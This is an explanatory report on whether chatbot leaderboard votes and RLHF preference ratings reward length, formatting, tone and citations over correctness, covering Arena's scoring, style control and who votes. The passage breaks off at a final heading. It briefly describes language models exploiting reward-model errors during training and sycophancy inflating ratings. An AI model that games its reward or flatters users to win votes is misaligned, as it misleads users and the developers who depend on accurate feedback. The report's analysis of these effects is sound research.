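# Do Users and Preference Leaderboards Reward Confidence, Agreement and Style over Correctness in AI Answers?

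## What a preference rating measures, and how it becomes a ranking or a training target

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a prompt. Their developers ask people to rate the replies, and use the ratings to compare models and train new ones. Some ratings come from paid raters, some from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a product, and some from visitors to Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two models for free. The site was called Chatbot Arena until 2025, then LMArena until it took its present name in 2026. For several years, researchers have asked whether such ratings reward length, good formatting, confidence or agreeableness as well as correctness.

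Suppose a visitor to the site asks whether an astronaut standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China. One model replies in a single line that the astronaut probably couldn't, since the wall seems too narrow to make out at that distance. The other model writes four paragraphs under headings, gives the wall's length and the dynasties that built it, and states flatly that it is the only human structure visible from the Moon. The short answer is correct, but the visitor votes for the long one.

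### What the vote records

The vote records which of two answers the visitor chose, but not why. The visitor may have believed the long answer, already known the truth but enjoyed the history anyway, or skimmed both answers and picked the one that looked like more work. On its *How It Works* page, Arena asks voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs", which allows for any of these reasons. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks only which of two answers is better because it could hardly hold so many different people to one grading standard.

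According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor writes a prompt, sees two answers side by side from unnamed models, and then picks a winner, calls a tie or marks both answers as bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation doesn't influence the choice, but anything a reader can see in the text still can.

*Approval* is a user's immediate verdict on an answer, such as a thumbs up or down, a rating or a pairwise vote. In a *pairwise vote*, a rater chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Continued use* is whether people come back over days, weeks or months, which firms call retention and can measure without asking anybody. *Perceived accuracy* is how likely a rater thinks an answer is to be correct, and *correctness* is whether it is. In the example, the visitor approved of the long answer, but the short one was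 correct. Perceived accuracy is unknown because nobody asked the visitor about it. Continued use is also unknown, since the visitor may return tomorrow, or may repeat the claim, hear that it is a myth and trust the chatbot less.

How much a vote reflects correctness depends partly on the instructions and time raters get. Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of 160 Arena comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models, and had graduate students judge them again. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and were told to check facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes a pair. They agreed with the original voters in 73 to 83% of cases and with one another in 79 to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was also 6 to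 13 percentage points higher among the students than among the original voters, so the public votes put the models in the right order but understated the difference between them. Because the sample is small and the models differed widely in quality, the study is a poor guide to what voters miss when comparing two strong models.

### From votes to a score

A leaderboard has to turn many such choices into one number per model. Averaging each model's win rate would mislead, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives every competitor a strength and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength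 b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the two strengths are equal, the exponent is zero and each model has an even chance of winning. As a's strength rises above b's, a's chance of winning approaches certainty. Arena estimates the strengths with a logistic regression, which finds the values that make the votes people cast most probable. Until December 2023 the site used Elo, the chess rating method, which updates a player's rating after every game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from the research group that then ran the site, explains that it switched because most language models, unlike chess players, do not improve or decline, so the order of the games need not matter. Under the post's rule for ties, each counts as half a win and half a loss.

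The published Arena score is this strength converted to the larger scale used for chess ratings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point lead on this scale means odds of about 10 to 1. Because the scale is logarithmic, a 100-point lead means odds of the fourth root of 10, or about 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance of winning a vote.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. If Arena added 500 points to every model's score, every prediction would stay the same, so a score doesn't measure what share of a model's answers are true. The basic formula also has no term for correctness. It counts each vote as a win or a loss regardless of the voter's reason, and a model can win even when both answers are wrong. The regression can include other terms, however. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine a pair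 much like the one in the Moon example, a terse model that gets its facts right and a flowery one that is weaker on substance. They add length and formatting to the regression to estimate models' strengths with those features held equal, a method they call style control.

### From votes to a trained model

Training uses the same mathematics with single answers in the place of whole models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which came closer to the goal. One neural network learned to predict their choices, and a second learned to act in ways that the first would score highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI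 to the language model GPT-3, with about 40 contractors as labellers. Their procedure ran as follows:

1. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a labeller ranks them. Each ranking yields a set of pairs, with a preferred and a rejected answer in each.
3. A separate network, the *reward model*, reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the network until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.
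4. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*. In the third step, the difference between two answers' rewards determines the predicted odds that a labeller will prefer one to the other, just as the difference between two models' strengths does on a leaderboard. For each pair, training minimises −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. This value is large when that probability was very low and close to zero when it was very high. In the fourth step, no person needs to read the answers, because the reward model has already been trained on human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues also penalise the language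 model for drifting too far from the first step's model, because training it to maximise reward can lead it to exploit the reward model's errors.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that the Bradley-Terry model does not carry over simply from rankings to rewards. Arena lists a model only after it has collected at least a thousand votes. In the OpenAI data, each answer appeared in at most eight comparisons, and the answers that the reward model scores later appeared in none. The reward model therefore has to generalise from the text, and it will use whatever features were associated with being chosen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats a reward model as a proxy inferred from comparisons during training and warns against reading it as an absolute measure.

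Raters' errors can be random or shared. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their raters would answer at random 10% of the time. Random errors add noise but do not favour any kind of answer, and more data reduces their influence. If most raters lean the same way, say towards longer answers, more data only helps the reward model learn that bias more exactly. Agreement between raters cannot show which kind of error is present. The OpenAI labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that figure would include any agreement that came from shared tastes or blind spots.

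The instructions given to labellers also matter in training. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluation they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on a different standard from the one used to evaluate the finished system.

RLHF is no longer the only method used in the final stages of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides these stages into imitating good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. He describes the preference stage as mostly about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

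Ratings can also shape a model without being used in its training, when a developer builds several versions and keeps the one people like best. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test multiple unreleased versions under anonymous labels. Arena reports the results privately after at least 1,000 votes. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the 2025 release of Llama 4. Arena tells voters in its *FAQ* that their feedback can influence "which models move forward".

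### Cue effects and reversals

A *cue* is a feature of an answer that raters can see at once and may take as a sign of quality, such as length or a confident tone. A *hedge* is wording that marks an answer as uncertain, and raters may take it as a sign of lower quality. A *cue effect* is the change in ratings that a cue causes when correctness is equal. A *reversal* occurs when a cue effect is large enough that raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

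Invented numbers on the Arena scale illustrate the difference. Suppose an assured tone adds 50 points, so that the assured answer wins 57% of votes when both answers are equally correct. Suppose also that being right adds 200 points, so that the right answer wins 76% of votes when both have the same tone. A right, hesitant answer would then lead a wrong, assured one by 150 points and win about 70% of votes. The assured tone raises the wrong answer's share from 24% to 30%, but most voters still choose the right answer. An experiment that compared only equally correct answers would find the 57% but could not predict this result, because it would not measure how much being right affects votes.

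How much correctness helps an answer depends on whether voters can recognize it. If the modest tone effect stays the same but no voter can check the answers, the 200-point advantage for correctness disappears and the wrong answer wins with 57% of the vote. A weak cue can therefore decide the vote when voters cannot see the error, though even a strong cue may fail when the error is obvious. To show that cues reverse the vote, a study has to compare a right answer with a wrong one on questions of realistic difficulty. It should also report the share of individual votes for the wrong answer separately from the majority result, since both affect leaderboards and reward models.

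### The argument in five premises

Critics argue that commercial feedback selects for answers that sound right over correct ones. Their argument has five premises.

1. Ratings respond to cues when correctness is equal.
2. Raters often miss errors, so reversals occur.
3. Developers train models on these ratings, or select models by them.
4. Training and selection of this kind move models towards the cues.
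5. Continued use and other signals do not correct the movement.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 alone support only the conclusion that models' answers will become longer, smoother or more confident than they would otherwise have been. Those answers might be no less accurate, and users might simply prefer them. The more serious conclusion, that feedback makes answers more polished but less accurate, also requires premise 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that a labeller "may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong", but the argument depends on how often that happens and on what kinds of question. Agreement with the user can also influence ratings, and researchers call it sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts support.

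Premise 3 is about what companies do. A developer may collect votes but give them little weight, or use them to judge tone and rely on other tests for accuracy. Premise 4 could fail even if the first three held, for example if developers corrected the ratings for length before using them, or if the penalty for drift kept the effect small. Testing Premise 4 requires comparing models before and after training on ratings, or comparing the versions a developer kept with those it dropped.

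Some developers also measure retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Users vote seconds after getting an answer, but someone who acts on a wrong answer may learn of the error a week later and stop using the product. If that happens often, these developers have a commercial reason to care about correctness even where votes don't reward it. If users seldom discover errors, or return because the answers are pleasant to read, retention will favor the same answers as votes do, and developers would need another check on correctness, such as tests with known answers.

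## Length, formatting and tone in Arena votes

Analysts have used the share of votes that Arena releases for research to test whether longer, more heavily formatted or more cheerful answers win more often. Longer answers win more often by a clear margin. Formatting and tone matter much less once the analysis controls for length. It is harder to tell whether voters use length as a cue, as premise 1 states, or prefer longer answers because they contain more of what they wanted.

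### How style control works

Arena's ordinary regression predicts a vote from the strengths of the two models and nothing else. Li and colleagues, who introduced style control in August 2024, added terms for visible differences between the two answers. The predicted chance that model A's answer wins becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, as before. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ (gamma) is a coefficient that the regression estimates from the votes. The first feature is length in tokens, which are the words and word fragments that language models read and write. The other three are the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in Markdown, the simple markup that chat sites display as formatted text.

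The calculation runs as follows:

1. For each vote, count the feature in answer A and in answer B.
2. Divide the difference by the sum: (A − B) / (A + B). The result is positive if A has more of the feature and negative if B has more.
3. Rescale the results across all votes so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers.
4. Fit the model strengths and the four coefficients together in one logistic regression.

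Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the answers' combined length. A difference of 20 tokens comes to about 0.02 on this measure for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

The coefficient on length is positive if the longer answer tends to win even after the regression accounts for which models wrote the two answers. Strength estimates then fall for models that won many of their votes with long answers and rise for models that won with short ones. The coefficients are on the same scale as the strengths, so each 0.01 likewise equals about 1.7 Arena points.

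### Length and formatting in the 2024 results

The original version of the post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, reports coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two equally strong models give answers with the same formatting, but one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer's odds of winning are e^0.249, or about 1.28 to 1. That is a 56% chance, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points, which is close to the 50 points given to an assured tone in the previous section's invented example. An increase of one standard deviation is worth about 5 points for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text.

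LMSYS did not publish how many words or tokens a standard deviation represents. If it were 0.3 on the relative measure, for instance, a 650-token answer would be one standard deviation longer than a 350-token answer. The shorter answer would still win 44% of the votes, so length is far from decisive in any single comparison. But a model whose answers were always one standard deviation longer than its rivals' would gain the full 43 points in its ordinary leaderboard score.

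The ranks of some models changed a good deal when LMSYS controlled for length, for formatting, or for both:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

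GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini were small, cheap models from OpenAI and xAI, and many observers had wondered why they ranked level with much larger ones. Style is part of the reason. The changes in rank overstate the changes in score, because mid-table models were so close together that several shared a rank. Rankings shifted similarly on the subset of harder prompts, where GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

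Claude 3 Opus gained more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, even though the formatting coefficients are small. One reason is that long answers usually contain more lists and headings. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056, so those coefficients then included some of the effect of length. Leaving out formatting raised the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267. A model's rank also depends on how much its answers differ from those of its rivals, so a small coefficient can still matter for a model that formats far less than they do.

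### Tone and emojis

By the spring of 2025, newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and a common explanation was that enthusiasm and emojis win votes. Chen, Chiang and colleagues tested this that April in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by adding both to the style-control regression. They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google, to sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. They instructed it to judge only the chatbot's manner and ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject.

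Cheerful answers tended to have higher simple win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me", where the user doesn't want a polite reply.

A 64% win rate corresponds to about 98 Arena points, more than twice the effect of a standard deviation of length. But these figures compare answers from different models, of different lengths, to different kinds of prompt. The regression controls for model, length and formatting. Its coefficient for length, 0.2381, was almost unchanged from the year before. The coefficient was 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0258 for a neutral one. Taken at face value, that gap equals 9 points, or a 51% win rate. The conversion is rough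 because Chen and colleagues do not explain how they scaled the tone categories. But even if the true gap were three times as large, the very positive answer would win only 54% of votes between equal models.

Most of the raw advantage of cheerful answers seems to come from other things they had in common, such as the models that wrote them. Length and formatting also account for some of it. When Chen and colleagues removed these two factors from the regression, the gap between very positive and neutral answers widened from 0.054 to 0.088. They still describe the effect of positive sentiment as strong, which is a fairer description of the win rates than of the coefficients.

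The coefficient for emojis was −0.0039 when the regression included length and formatting and −0.0048 when it did not. Both are so close to zero that emojis probably had no effect, and neither shows the bonus that the common explanation assumed. Emojis may have appeared in many winning answers only because those answers were also long and friendly.

Controlling for style, tone and emojis together lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7. Because the controls also cover length, these changes cannot be attributed to tone alone.

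### Citations, loading time and length on other platforms

Visitors to Arena's text board may be unusual. Several other platforms collect the same kind of vote, and some show features that plain chat lacks.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application. Users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally shows them a second, anonymous answer to compare with the first. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (Users could also call a tie, so the figures do not add up to 100%.) A 2,000-token difference is very large, well over a thousand words, and these win rates do not account for which models wrote the answers. When Scale AI controlled for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models on the leaderboard, fell from 1st to 4th, and the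 smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 5th to 10th. Controlling for Markdown moved OpenAI's o3, whose raw output was often plain text, from 9th to 5th.

Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggests that people may read a delay as a sign of careful thought. However, models with an extended "thinking" mode are slower and did better than the standard versions on difficult prompts, so some of the slow answers may have deserved their votes. Controlling for loading time moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, but the regression cannot show whether this removed a bias or a real advantage.

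Voters comparing search-enabled models tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on such models through a separate tab of the Arena site. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so one standard deviation more citations corresponds to about 36 points, or a 55% win rate between otherwise equal models. The coefficient for length was 0.334, higher than in ordinary chat. It was only 0.156 for simple factual lookups, which fits the idea that people want short answers to such questions.

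Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model read each page cited in about 800 conversations and judge whether it supported the claim next to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Answers with more supporting citations won more votes (coefficient 0.285), and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). This is some of the better evidence for a pure cue, because an irrelevant citation gives the reader no reason to believe the claim. It isn't conclusive, though, because answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of both kinds, and voters may have liked the extra claims.

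Later work on citations is mixed. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) also found that longer answers with more citations won more votes overall. But it found that citation count had no significant effect when both answers cited at least one news source, although the smaller sample also made an effect harder to detect. On a platform for scientific questions, *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they discussed each reference only briefly, and that more selective answers often lost. *SciArena* (2025), which studied votes by researchers on another science platform, found that citation count had a weaker effect than on Search Arena and that these expert voters clearly preferred citations that supported the claim.

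The same experts responded less to length, as the published coefficients show:

| Votes | Source | Length coefficient | Arena points per standard deviation | Win rate between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat, August 2024 | LMSYS | 0.249 | 43 | 56% |
| Text chat, April 2025 | Chen and colleagues | 0.238 | 41 | 56% |
| Questions about images | *SciArena* | 0.27 | 47 | 57% |
| Search, all prompts | Miroyan and colleagues | 0.334 | 58 | 58% |
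| Search, factual lookups | Miroyan and colleagues | 0.156 | 27 | 54% |
| Scientific literature, expert voters | *SciArena* | 0.141 | 24 | 54% |

The comparison is approximate because the standard deviation of length varies by platform. The April 2025 figure appears to be the newest that Arena has published for its text board.

### Correcting an AI judge for length

Many developers replace human voters with a language model that compares answers, because it is cheaper and faster. AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length could easily sway GPT-4 Turbo's choices. The baseline model scores 50% against its own answers by definition. It scored 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible while keeping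 all the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked to give as much detail as possible.

The correction by Dubois and colleagues resembles style control. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how the model would have scored if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. After the correction, the concise and detailed versions scored 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer together than before. Some models with short answers gained a lot, and an older version of GPT-4 moved up 20 places.

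The correction also brought the AI judge's rankings closer to people's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. With so few models, the increase could be partly luck (Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance).

The human ranking that the corrected judge matched still included people's taste for longer answers, because Arena had not yet introduced style control. Dubois and colleagues used Arena only as the best available measure, and warned that its visitors might also focus on surface features. Their result does suggest that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than people did. A developer who trusts an AI judge may therefore select for longer answers more strongly than human votes would.

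### Where Arena applies style control now

Arena still uses style control, but not by default on every leaderboard. In August 2025, it noticed that response style had different effects in search than in chat, and made ordinary Bradley-Terry scores the default on its search leaderboard "while we study search specific style effects". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which runs to late October 2026, records no reversal.

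Style-controlled scores seem to be the default for the text board. Arena confirms in its FAQ that it adds features to the regression for style control. In 2026 a user complained in *Text style control is out of sync*, a forum thread started by andreferretti, that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the published table of style-controlled text scores. An Arena account replied that it had updated the table, which makes sense only if the table is meant to match the site's ranking. The changelog does not state the default for each of the other boards. Arena has published its ranking code, including the code for style control, so outsiders can calculate scores with and without style control on the data that the company releases.

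Arena now uses the same method to correct for other influences on votes. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each bias to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. These biases are easier to correct for than length because neither has anything to do with the quality of an answer.

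### Length as a cue or as substance

Measuring the effect of a cue such as length on votes requires holding correctness equal, and style control does not do this. It adjusts for each model's average strength, but not for which answer was better in a given vote. Suppose two equally strong models get the same math problem. One works through the steps and reaches the right answer, while the other guesses wrongly in a single line. A vote for the first answer raises the length coefficient, even if the voter checked the result and cared only about correctness. LMSYS gives nearly the same example in its list of limitations.

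The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If voters dislike padding, the coefficient averages that dislike with their liking for useful length, and so understates how much they like useful length.

Researchers disagree about the role length plays in votes. LMSYS treats it as a confounder, an outside factor that distorts the comparison between models. Dubois and colleagues treat it as a mediator, a step in the chain from model to vote. In their view, a developer's training makes the model write at length, and the length wins votes. On this second view, the controlled score is a useful estimate of how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. But a model that writes more because it has more to say loses credit for it, and in that case the style-controlled score is no closer to measuring accuracy than the ordinary one.

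Dubois and colleagues constructed an extreme case of such overcorrection. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, since most of the replies were useless. The simplest form of length control raised it to 25.9%, because the regression treated the losses as an effect of length. A safeguard in the published version reduced this to 12.2%. No developer would release such a model, but a milder form of the same error could help any model whose answers are short because they leave out something important.

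The most direct evidence that voters favour longer answers for their content comes from the scientists' votes. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and added a measure of how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. An answer with one standard deviation more unique content was 4.2 percentage points more likely to win. With this measure included, the estimated effect of length was −1.2 points and not statistically significant. The scientists also preferred answers with fewer citations in total but a wider range of sources. Their apparent preference for length in the original analysis may therefore have been a preference for extra material. That material wasn't necessarily correct, since an invented fact missing from the other answer also counts as unique content.

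For ordinary Arena voters, the nearest equivalent is Liu (2026), which compares models of similar quality. Liu used eleven surface features to predict the winners of about 98,000 text votes, without any information about which models wrote the answers or what the answers said. Given a random winning answer and a random losing one, this method identified the winner 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Word count was the best predictor. Bullet points had a slightly negative effect, and a score for sycophantic language had no detectable effect.

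Some of this success arises because stronger models also tend to write more. When Liu looked only at pairs of models with similar overall win rates, the features picked the winner 58.5% of the time, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Paragraph structure and bullet points became relatively more important. The result shows that style remains associated with winning when the models are about equally good, but 58.5% accuracy is too low to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between them. The objection about correctness applies here too, because two models that are equally good overall can give answers of very different quality to the same question.

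A randomised experiment could show whether formatting itself changes votes. Researchers would make two versions of an answer, with the same words but different formatting, and show each to randomly chosen voters against the same rival answer. In August 2024 LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials on length and Markdown. Arena does not appear to have published any since, and the tone analysis eight months later was again observational.

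The tools for such a trial exist. In *MDEval*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers in Markdown while keeping the text the same as far as possible, then scored each original answer's formatting against the rewritten version. But when they asked people to choose between two answers, the answers came from different models, so the content varied along with the formatting.

Length is harder to randomise than formatting, because almost any added sentence also adds content. The instructions that Dubois and colleagues gave their model changed length and content together, and a machine judged the answers. An experimenter could pad an answer with repetition, but that would test whether people like padding, and few developers would claim they do. A better experiment would use questions with known answers, with short and long versions of both a right and a wrong reply. Comparing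 short and long replies that are equally correct would measure the effect of length, and comparing the long wrong reply with the short right one would show how often length leads people to prefer the wrong answer.

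## Who votes in chatbot arenas, and what they ask

Voters can reward a correct answer only if the question has one and they can recognise it. Arena has little control over either, because visitors write their own prompts and anyone can vote.

### The voters

Arena does not recruit or pay its voters. They visit out of curiosity or for free access to AI models, and vote while they are there. Sacra's *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*, a research note for investors, compares the site to Nielsen, which measures television audiences. AI developers pay for the data that the voters produce.

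Few conversations on the site seem to end in a vote. In February 2026, almost three years after its launch, Arena reported a total of over 5 million votes. *Chatbot Arena Uitleg* (2026), a blog post by the chatbot vendor Messenger Bot, repeats Arena's claim that the site handles about 60 million conversations a month. Even if that figure is too high, votes come only from the small share of conversations in which a visitor was willing to judge the answers.

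Outsiders know very little about the people who vote in chatbot arenas. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* points out that the votes Arena releases do not identify the voter, so 200 votes could come from 200 people or from a few enthusiasts. Each vote has a time, a language and some topic tags, but researchers cannot see the voter's age, country or education, whether the voter knew the subject, or how long they spent reading. Language is a poor guide to country, since people all over the world write prompts in English.

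These gaps matter because different people prefer different models. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied over 100,000 comparisons on Scale AI's rival platform, where they could link votes to professions. They found that a user's profession strongly affected both what they asked and which models they preferred. The subject of the prompt did not fully explain the differences in preference. If programmers are overrepresented among Arena's voters, its ranking partly reflects their tastes, and nobody outside the company can correct for that.

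### The prompts

Programmers seem to be overrepresented, judging by the prompts. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, from November 2025, reports a similar share for the site as a whole, with 28% of prompts in software, 25% in writing and language, and 17% in science. One prompt can belong to several categories, and "writing" includes translations and edits as well as stories.

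Creative writing in the narrower sense, such as poems, jokes and parodies, is less common. In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, Li, Chiang and colleagues tested an AI classifier for it on a random sample of Arena prompts. They report that the classifier labelled 96.1% of the prompts correctly and found 96.6% of the creative ones, but that only 66.7% of the prompts it marked as creative were. These figures imply that about 8% of the sample was creative writing.

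Some visitors are only trying out the site. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting, such as "hi there", and 205 that asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a well-known test question for chatbots. A reply to a greeting has almost nothing to get right or wrong, yet voters picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, compared with 72.5% in the data as a whole. Jung and colleagues regard these choices as arbitrary. Some voters may instead have preferred the warmer or longer reply, in which case their votes would reflect only style.

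Nobody appears to have measured what share of all prompts has a checkable answer. For mathematics, Jung and colleagues used an AI model to pick out the problems with a definite solution, and found 2,773, or 2% of all the votes. Many programming prompts are checkable too, as are simple factual questions, so the full share must be much higher than 2%. But a checkable answer is of little use if the voter doesn't check it. Five prompts that Arena has published as examples show the range:

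| Prompt | Could a vote on it test correctness? |
|---|---|
| Solve x² + x + 2 = 0 | Yes. The equation has no real solutions and two complex ones, which a voter can check by substitution. |
| Write a web proxy in Python, using only the standard library | Yes, if the voter runs both programs. Reading the code is much less reliable. |
| Explain Kakutani's fixed point theorem and its use in game theory | Only if the voter already knows the mathematics or looks it up. |
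| Remove staghorn algae from an aquarium | Hardly. The voter will learn which advice works some weeks after voting. |
| Describe the colour yellow as if it were a texture | No. There is no correct answer. |

The third and fourth prompts are the most worrying for critics of voting, because the answers can contain important errors that a voter who needed to ask is poorly equipped to notice. That voter may have little to judge by except how thorough and confident each answer sounds.

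### Hard and expert prompts

LMArena publishes separate rankings for more demanding prompts. It counts a prompt as "hard" if it meets at least six of seven criteria, among them specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. About a third of prompts qualify. The newer "expert" label covers only 5.5%. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, assigns it by judging whether the prompt's reasoning and framing are typical of an expert in the field. Most expert prompts also count as hard. The exceptions, 1.7% of all prompts, are mainly advanced questions on non-technical subjects, such as one about the miscommunication that led to a railway incident.

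The label describes the prompt, not the person who wrote it. A question from a graduate exam gets the same label whether it comes from a student or from the professor who wrote the exam, though only the professor could grade the answers.

Votes separate models more clearly on expert prompts. LMArena compared the top 30 models using equal numbers of votes and found that their scores spanned 56 points on prompts in general, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. These gaps imply that the first model would beat the thirtieth in 58% of votes on prompts in general and 62% on expert prompts. Better models may have a larger advantage on difficult questions, or the people who ask those questions may judge more carefully. Experts may also have stronger tastes in style.

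One comparison supports the first two explanations. LMArena compared its expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work that uses experts' judgements. The five models that appeared in both were in the same order, except that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. GPT-4o, which did well with voters in general, came last of the five on both lists. This agreement is encouraging, but five models are too few to show that expert votes measure accuracy.

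### What the filters remove

Before it calculates scores, Arena removes duplicate prompts, conversations in which a visitor tries to find out which model is answering, and votes from users whose voting pattern looks anomalous. Many visitors send the same few test questions, and some vote in ways that don't look like honest comparison. Arena may therefore discard many of the greetings and repeated questions that Jung and colleagues counted in the released data.

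Planted or careless votes can change a leaderboard's rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million were enough to change the top of the ranking. It also cites a test of careless voting in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. A filter can catch a user who always votes for one company, but is much less likely to catch someone who skims two answers and picks the longer one.

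### Votes from ordinary chats

Since 12 May 2026, the leaderboards have also included votes from comparisons the site inserts into ordinary chats, where people did not set out to compare models. According to Arena, the prompts in these chats are longer and harder than usual, and more often involve code or detailed instructions. They also come with earlier turns of the conversation. In these respects, they are probably closer to everyday use than questions people ask to test models.

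But the site interrupts people to ask for these votes, and they tend to favour the left-hand answer, which suggests that some of them did not weigh the two answers equally. The ordinary votes from 2025 show no such tendency. In the data that Jung and colleagues analysed, the left-hand answer won 35.8% of the time and the right-hand one 36.7%. A likely reason for the difference is that people who choose to compare two answers usually read both, while people who are interrupted often pick the first acceptable one.

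Voters' preference for models from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns is harder to interpret. Someone who has been chatting with a Claude model may like the way Claude models write, or the new answer may fit better with the earlier ones.

The inserted comparisons also produce no ties, because Arena counts only votes for one side. In ordinary comparisons, 27.5% of voters called a tie or marked both answers as bad, and "both bad" is the only vote that lets a person reject two wrong answers. In an inserted comparison, someone who spots errors in both answers can only skip the vote, so the leaderboard doesn't record their judgment.

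### How few votes can change the top rank

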